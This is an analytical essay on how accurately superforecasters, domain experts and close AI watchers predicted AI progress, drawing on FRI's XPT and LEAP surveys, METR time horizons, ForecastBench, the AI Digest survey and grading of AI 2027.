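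Trend extrapolation is harder to dismiss, because it fits both slow and fast change. But an AI benchmark may have several trends to choose from. On MATH, a straight line at the 2.9 points a month that Steinhardt measured would have passed 100% by December 2023, while a line through the scores before Minerva would have stayed near the bottom of the scale. Extrapolation does well on average, but forecasters still have to decide which past data are relevant.

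The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 84th percentile. FRI found weak evidence that these median forecasts beat a forecast of no change, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

But pooling can't cancel errors that everyone shares. Suppose everyone's forecast is too low by 10 points for a common reason, and individual forecasts also vary around that level with a standard deviation of 20 points. One person's average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500, a typical error of about 22 points. If 80 people's individual errors are independent, the squared error of their average is

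10² + 20²/80 = 105,

a typical error of just over 10 points. Adding another thousand people would hardly reduce it further. The superforecasters' low numbers on AI look like this kind of shared error, since the probabilities in the table describe them as a group and were low on all four questions.

### Why four AI questions count for less than four

Four surprises in the same direction would be strong evidence that superforecasters misjudge AI if the questions were independent. If forecasters correctly gave each of four independent events a 10% chance, there would be only a 1 in 10,000 chance of all four happening.

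But all four AI results depended on the same progress in language models. Companies trained larger models on more and better data and taught them to reason in steps, which raised scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading together. The systems that reached Olympiad gold were also language models. Without that progress, all four results would probably have been disappointing.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a wave, that each result has an 80% chance of happening if the wave comes, and that each has a 2.2% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of each result is still 10%:

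0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.022 ≈ 0.1.

However, the chance of all four is now about 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or 4%. Well-calibrated forecasters should expect such results about once in 25 times, not once in 10,000 as it first seemed.

Statisticians can express the same point as an effective number of questions. If errors on any two of *n* questions have a correlation of *r*, then for estimating the average error they are worth about

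*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions. With four questions and a correlation of 0.7, this comes to 1.3. Nobody knows the true correlation here, but it is surely well above zero.

The comparison between superforecasters and experts weakens for the same reason. Each row of the earlier table can be treated roughly as a yes-or-no event. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, and gave each benchmark result 2.2 to 3.5 times the probability. If the four results were independent, these ratios could be multiplied, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the results were effectively one event, the groups' averages of 24.6% and 9.7% are a better guide, and they favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. Someone who initially trusted superforecasters twice as much as experts on AI would become almost certain that the experts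 were better if the results were independent, but would only slightly prefer the experts if the results were one event.

The Hypermind results add less independent evidence than one might hope. Different people made those forecasts a year earlier, but two of the benchmarks were the same, and the models that beat them belonged to the same wave.

Forecasters can still be faulted for their forecasts despite the correlation, because they could have predicted the general progress behind it. Minerva's result was public for the last four months of the tournament, and superforecasters who took it as a sign of general progress in language models had reason to raise all four forecasts. They gave lower probabilities than the experts on all four questions, which suggests that they gave fast progress less weight even before anyone knew the outcomes.

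Correlated errors are also worse than independent ones for anyone relying on the forecasts. A government that planned around the superforecasters' forecasts in late 2022 would have been unprepared for AI to improve at mathematics, reading and general knowledge at the same time, with no errors in the other direction to compensate.

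## Repeated surveys of experts and superforecasters since 2025

The XPT ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its results can't show whether superforecasters changed their expectations afterwards. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides some evidence on this. Since June 2025, FRI has sent experts, superforecasters and members of the public a new set of questions about AI roughly every month, and it plans to continue for three years. It has also begun repeating earlier questions to see how the answers change.

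### The panel and its questions

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, or waves. They included 119 people working on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. FRI looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, so many of the experts do not build AI systems.

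Staff at the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people FRI invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. FRI weighted the experts' answers to correct for both imbalances, which changed the results very little.

Most of the panel's 60 superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a year of the IARPA tournament. Others qualified later through their accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, so LEAP's definition of a superforecaster is slightly looser than the XPT's. The third group is about 1,400 members of the public.

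Each wave has five or six questions. Participants give the probability of an event for some and a single best estimate for others. For uncertain quantities, they usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. FRI pays them a fee for each survey and rewards accuracy on questions that resolve soon enough. Superforecasters spend a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public.

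In the first three waves, in the summer of 2025, the forecasts of superforecasters and experts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of comparisons. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% and more in 4%, so they were still the more cautious group when the two differed, as in 2022. Forecasts were also similar among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers.

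### Questions about what the panel will conclude

People may still disagree in 2030 about whether AI progress has been fast, which makes forecasts of it hard to score. FRI therefore described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario and asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. FRI first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the 23% was a forecast of the share of panelists who would choose it.

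The two numbers can differ a lot. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the panelist expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid", and otherwise 20%. The expected share is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

FRI scores this question by squared error, so the panelist's best answer is 35%. If FRI used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. Neither number is the panelist's probability of rapid progress.

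Few people would do this calculation during a survey, and the question was three and a half pages long. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. Nobody knows how many others did, so the 23% does not reliably measure either the share of panelists or the probability of rapid progress.

FRI corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended this type of question, arguing that researchers can score the answers and that a panel's verdict is more trustworthy than any one member's, and said its main findings did not depend on this question. titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand, but recommended asking for the probability directly alongside a question that can be scored.

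Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. A panelist who expects less progress than this still has to choose "slow", and the description may lead others to expect more.

### Coding and mathematics

Benchmark questions avoid this problem because anyone can look up the score. In the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best result on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher,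 so AI reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early.

Superforecasters disagreed widely about this benchmark. The most optimistic quarter of them expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. On most of the wave's questions, the superforecasters' median was similar to the experts'. Where the two groups differed, experts usually expected more progress.

The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commenting on FRI's post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. A forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems. The previous best models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

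Luck matters a good deal with so few problems. A model that would solve 14% of such problems in the long run has about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If ten equally good models tried independently, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − 0.952¹⁰ ≈ 39%.

Real models tend to succeed on the same problems, so the true figure would be lower. But the state-of-the-art score is the best of many attempts, so forecasters should expect it to exceed a typical model's long-run ability, especially on a small benchmark.

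The first wave included a question about FrontierMath, whose problems resemble ones that might take a mathematics doctoral student several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%, according to Murphy and colleagues. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. Across the three waves combined, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts.

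These LEAP forecasts covered only Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark. Tier 4 is much harder, and some panelists noted in the second wave that AI systems had solved fewer than 10% of its problems. A year later, in September 2026, QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4. A system that solves nearly all the hardest problems should easily exceed 75% on the other tiers, so by 2026 AI had almost certainly passed the median forecast for 2030.

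### The Millennium Prize question

In the second wave, in August and September 2025, experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert probabilities of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and describes the superforecasters' forecasts as largely similar.

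The first two numbers are close to a simple base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, or 0.04 a year. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within *t* years is

1 − *e*^(−0.04*t*).

This gives about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040, counting from September 2025. The match could be a coincidence, but the experts' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were no higher than a forecaster could have reached without considering AI.

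Many panelists with low forecasts cited the base rate. They also doubted that AI could produce the new concepts such problems require. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about them. Panelists with high forecasts pointed to AI's gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and to Google DeepMind's claim to be close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, which concerns fluid flow.

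In November 2026 AI helped to prove a different one, the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed. If this counts, the Brier scores are 0.81 for a 10% forecast for 2027, 0.64 for a 20% forecast for 2030, and 0.16 for the 60% forecast for 2040.

The question's wording makes it too early to count it as resolved. One panelist noted that AI's contribution must be "likely not producible without AI", so whoever judges the question must decide whether mathematicians could have made that contribution without AI.

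The prize's rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and the only award so far took more than seven. Many panelists with low forecasts thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet, whatever AI achieved. If they read the question correctly, it can't resolve before late 2028. In that case, their low probabilities partly reflect the committee's timetable and are weaker evidence that they underestimated AI.

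### The time-horizon forecast

LEAP's clearest test of trend extrapolation is its question about the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, as measured by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. During the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. For the end of 2026, the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours, the median expert 3.4 and the median member of the public 3.

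There were about 8.4 months left in the year, so the superforecasters' median implies a doubling time of

8.4 × ln 2 / ln(3.5/1.5) ≈ 6.9 months.

METR measured a considerably faster trend. Its original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Both trends are for the 50% success horizon, but the 80% horizon will grow at the same rate if the ratio between the two stays constant.

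On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 18 days, the horizon had risen by four fifths of the increase that superforecasters expected by the end of the year. The table shows the horizons that different doubling times would produce by 31 December.

| Doubling time | Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April | Starting from 3.1 hours on 8 May |
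|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours | 11.9 hours |
| 3.6 months | 7.5 hours | 13.9 hours |

After the May result, the forecast of 3.5 hours would be right only if progress almost stopped, with a doubling time of nearly four years for the rest of the year.

The table's second column shows that forecasters could have expected more than 3.5 hours even without knowing about Mythos. The right-hand column probably exaggerates the pace of progress, because it starts just after a large jump. Records arrive at irregular intervals, and a forecaster who starts from a new one should usually expect a pause. But starting from an old record tends to understate progress, and the 1.5-hour figure was evidently out of date. The XPT superforecasters had made a similar mistake when they forecast MATH scores from a record that Minerva had already beaten.

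By November, public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This number can't be compared directly with the forecast of 3.5 hours, because a model completes longer tasks half the time than it completes four times out of five. A standard way to relate the two is an S-curve. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

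1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

The chance is 80% when (*t*/*h*)ᵇ equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). With *b* = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so 27 hours becomes about 6.8 hours. An 80% horizon of only 3.5 hours would be just over an eighth of the 50% horizon, which requires *b* to be about 0.68. The superforecasters' median was therefore probably too low, and the Mythos result alone makes it look too cautious. But METR changed its set of tasks, so this conversion is only a rough guide.

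Equal percentage increases in the time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while outside this range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This gave forecasters in 2026 some reason to expect horizons to double more slowly than they had between two and 30 minutes, although METR's latest figures show no such slowdown.

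The results also depend on the type of task. METR tried tasks that require judgement, such as designing evaluations, and its staff considered none of the AI models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's results suggest. At 80% success, Naam finds that extrapolations of METR's results are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is a reason not to treat the benchmark as a measure of AI's usefulness at work, but it doesn't excuse the forecasts, because the LEAP question was about the benchmark.

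### How superforecasters' views changed

Participants in the eighth wave also forecast when an AI model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters' two time-horizon forecasts together imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours some time in 2028 requires about 1.2 doublings, or one every 10 to 20 months. The experts' forecasts, 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours some time in 2030, imply one doubling every 29 to 39 months.

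Both groups seem to have expected the trend to weaken soon, although medians for separate questions don't have to be exactly consistent, and some forecasters may have wanted to allow for a long delay. If METR's four-month trend continued from the May result, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours before the end of October 2026.

The table compares the two groups on questions from different waves.

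| Question | When asked | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 2025 | 8% | 20% |
| AI's share of US electricity use, 2030 | 2025 | 6% | 7% |
| Share of new US drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 2025 | 45% | 25% |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Winter 2025–26 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 80% time horizon at end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours |
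| Eight-hour tasks at 80% success | Spring 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Spring 2026 | 2047 | 2050 |

Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on all four of the later questions. But the questions changed along with the dates, so the table can't show how much superforecasters changed their views. LEAP's experts are also a different group from the XPT's, so superforecasters could have come to expect faster progress than the experts without changing their own forecasts.

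In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10.

Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', which roughly halved the gap between them. The outcome that superforecasters most often thought most likely changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 (38%) to "technology of the century" in 2026 (43%).

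Of the matched participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one level. The outcome is distant, so nobody can yet tell whether the revisions made the forecasts more accurate. But they do show that superforecasters can change their views about AI in general, which four months of argument in the XPT had barely changed.

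The AGI dates in the table should be read with FRI's definition in mind. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that excelled at programming and mathematics but failed at one such occupation would not qualify.

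The 2047 median also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median superforecaster considered 80% likely. Combining the two medians gives roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

as the chance of AGI by 2047, so 2047 is not the date by which superforecasters thought AGI more likely than not. Their lead over the experts is also small compared with the experts' own uncertainty, since the median expert's middle half of outcomes runs from 2039 to 2065.

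Panelists again had to predict the panel's own conclusion, in this case whether more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. They gave a probability rather than a share of votes, which removed one source of confusion, but their answers still combined a forecast about AI with a forecast about how readily other panelists would recognise AGI.

### When AI would match superforecasters

Superforecasters have also predicted when AI would overtake them at forecasting. In each round of ForecastBench, FRI's benchmark for AI forecasting, AI systems give probabilities on 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half of the questions from data series, for example whether an inflation measure will rise by a given date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, for example whether a conflict will cause at least 100 military casualties.

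In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compared superforecasters with large language models in *How well can large language models predict the future?* They used Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. The researchers fitted a straight line to successive models' scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

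They also found that GPT-4.5 had largely copied the prices it was shown on market questions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of the 122 matched them exactly. Market prices are accurate, so copying them gives a good score without much forecasting skill.

In LEAP's fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public 2033. FRI described superforecasters as the most bullish group. Good Judgment objected to this in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, because many of those who gave early dates also doubted that beating the benchmark would mean much. Superforecasters had answered the questions only once, in 2024, while AI systems get many attempts, so one of them might eventually beat that score by luck. Many questions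 also suit AI because they are about weather, sport or financial data.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. But the quoted doubts came from participants in FRI's survey. They are also consistent with the early date, since a forecaster can expect AI to pass a test soon partly because the test is easy.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce the final probability. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

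FRI could not statistically rule out parity between superforecasters and the systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, the figure was 14% to 16%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy or with a small lead for superforecasters.

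Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeated the objection about the 2024 scores and added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, unlike in the original tournaments. It also complained that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, were really data questions, and that FRI had not checked whether the new systems were copying market prices.

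These objections weaken the claim that AI matches superforecasters at their best. They weaken the straight-line projection less, because it was about scores on this benchmark. FRI found probable parity four months before the projected date, well inside the projection's interval. The superforecasters' median of 2028 looks late by comparison, but they were asked when AI would beat the score, not match it. Superforecasters were still ahead by a tenth of a point in the October 2026 figures that Harford reported, so AI could still take until 2028 to pass them.

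FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Metaculus already runs a contest that collects new human forecasts and compares them with those of AI systems, or bots. The human team is ten "Pros", whom Metaculus selects for their records on its site and for explaining their reasoning clearly, so they are not superforecasters in the strict sense. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see those forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions, which avoids rewarding bots that were merely lucky on the questions they shared with the Pros.

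On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gave the actual outcome to the probability the Pros gave it. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
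| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.25%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a *p*-value of 0.935, so the sample provides no real evidence that either team was better.

This near-tie supports FRI's finding, because the human forecasts were new and the Pros could work together. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as showing that Pros led the bots "by a large margin", which was true in early 2025 but not in 2026. However, the questions were short-term, and those in the spring contest all resolved within about five months, so neither team had to forecast several years of technological change.

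A year of results like these changed the forecaster Robert de Neufville's mind. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, and that hard-to-quantify judgement matters less in forecasting than he had supposed (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). He has been working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he isn't a neutral observer.

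The best human forecasters still had an edge as individuals. Professional forecasters took six of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer ranking, including the first four. They had taken nine of the top ten in the spring.

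## How people who follow AI closely did over the same period

In LEAP's surveys, superforecasters and domain experts mostly gave similar forecasts, and AI soon passed both groups' medians on several measures. Both groups may have known too little about AI, since many of LEAP's experts don't build AI systems. Forecasts by people who follow the field closely help test this explanation, because if they made the same errors, more attention to AI would not have been enough to avoid them.

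### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited most of the 421 participants through its newsletter and on X. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Nobody had selected the participants for accuracy, although a few had strong forecasting records.

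The table compares their median forecasts with the results. The figures in brackets are the best scores after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, by which time some people had already answered.

| Benchmark | Subject | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
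| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that a system starts with and 1 is the score of a human expert's solution.

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The FrontierMath median makes the forecasters look more skilful than they were, because AI Digest combined answers whose errors partly cancelled. The median among people who answered before the o3 announcement was about 30% below the result, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it.

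Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, so these participants were well calibrated overall. But fewer than two in five participants gave a usable range, and those who did may have been the more careful forecasters.

Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen participants and suggested two reasons for the large error on Cybench. Some participants called the tasks hard but didn't extrapolate from the existing trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well in hacking competitions attracts scrutiny. This second group misjudged the companies' incentives, which is a different mistake from underestimating the technology. Anthropic did publish its result, reporting that its Opus 4.5 model solved 32 of 39 tasks.

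On SWE-bench Verified, some participants argued that scores usually rise quickly towards the ceiling once they reach the steep part of an S-curve, and they knew that companies were trying hard to improve their scores. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the score stopped at 81%. Measured in log-odds, the median participant predicted about twice the actual gain over o3's score on SWE-bench Verified, but only about half the actual gain on Cybench.

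Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate than those who expected such machines later. Their mean accuracy score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, against +0.059 for the other group (higher is better). The difference is tiny on a scale where individual results ran from about −6 to 2, and it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away if they consider benchmarks a poor measure of how close it is.

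### Why the revenue forecast was too low

The participants were proportionally further off about revenue than about any of the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

AI Digest had given participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better estimate for the end of that year is $6.4 billion. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.90, which can be split into two parts:

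outdated starting figure: 6.4 / 4.7 ≈ 1.36

underestimated growth: (30.4 / 6.4) / (16 / 4.7) ≈ 1.40.

About half of the error, in proportional terms, came from the outdated figure. The rest came from expecting revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4 when it grew by a factor of 4.75. Participants who followed AI closely and expected rapid progress still underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow.

Participants had mixed results on other questions about the wider world. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for their ability to act autonomously, and 30% for their usefulness in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Participants also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important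 problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey, but somewhat overestimated progress on most of the benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue. In January 2026, Cotra published new forecasts, including one for the 50% time horizon on METR's software tests. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend, slightly less than two doublings a year, implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

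In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that the January forecast already felt much too conservative. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

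Later evidence falls between the two forecasts. In November, METR reported that the record was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, starting from mid-January, it would reach about 44 hours by the end of December. The longest horizon METR had reported for public models by November was 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. The January forecast was therefore probably too low, and the revision looks too high by a larger margin. Both comparisons are rough because the tasks changed.

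Cotra had also listed five feats she thought AI had about an 80% chance of achieving by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She assessed them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game, and several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. AI could probably make a passable visual novel, a kind of interactive story. One of the harder feats was to write a paper fit for a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. Cotra thought AI's new proofs met this target in spirit, though some readers doubted that AI could explain them well enough to write the paper. AI was still nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

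She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Ten forecasts are too few to support such a precise estimate. Her probabilities imply

5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5

successes over the year. If successes came at a steady rate, about three would have come by mid-August, and three or four did. The evidence for faster progress is much stronger in mathematics, where AI was well ahead of her forecasts, than in logistics or video, where it was roughly on schedule.

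### Where *AI 2027* was too fast

Some people who follow AI closely have expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates all programming and then becomes superintelligent within a year. The following February, two of the group's members, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a milestone that the scenario placed 20 months away would take about 31 months. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, which would shorten the wait to about 27 months.

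The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company in the scenario. But its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Revenue later moved further ahead of the scenario, according to a reply from the graders quoted by Second Thoughts.

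AI also helped programmers less than the scenario predicted, mainly because the group had overestimated how much it was helping at the start. The group wrote *AI 2027* before METR published a trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project later judged that AI sped up research at the end of 2025 only about as much as the group had originally assumed for the start of the year.

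The overall figure of 65% depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. An error in the graph that the group first published also affects the comparison. METR's measured time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model. The second figure accounts for METR's revised set of tasks, according to an AI Futures Project footnote.

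The scenario looks much too fast when compared with work inside AI companies. Naam calculates that the scenario's time horizons at 80% success were 111 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times those in Google's. Much of that gap comes from using real research tasks instead of METR's tests, so it doesn't mean the group misread the benchmark trend by a factor of 100.

*AI 2027* described the course of events that its creators considered most likely, which can be earlier than their median forecast. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next seven years, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029. Grading the scenario as a median forecast would make its creators look more overoptimistic than they were.

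### Todd's ranking of the groups

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He considered *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted.

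Todd is a member of the LEAP panel and scored his own forecasts too. He had forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest participants came much closer with less information. Months before Todd joined the panel, they had forecast 40% for the end of 2025.

He explains that the pace had increased in 2024 and that he couldn't tell whether the increase would last, so he often forecast values halfway between the old and new trends. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. After correcting both mistakes, he forecast that the 80% time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026, well above the LEAP medians.

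The LEAP surveys support only part of Todd's ranking. In summer 2025, most of the superforecasters' forecasts were indistinguishable from the experts', and where the two groups differed, the superforecasters were more cautious. By spring 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast for the time horizon was slightly higher than the experts'. The public's median was lower than both, and its FrontierMath forecast for 2030 was far below the experts', so ranking superforecasters and the public together at the bottom is misleading.

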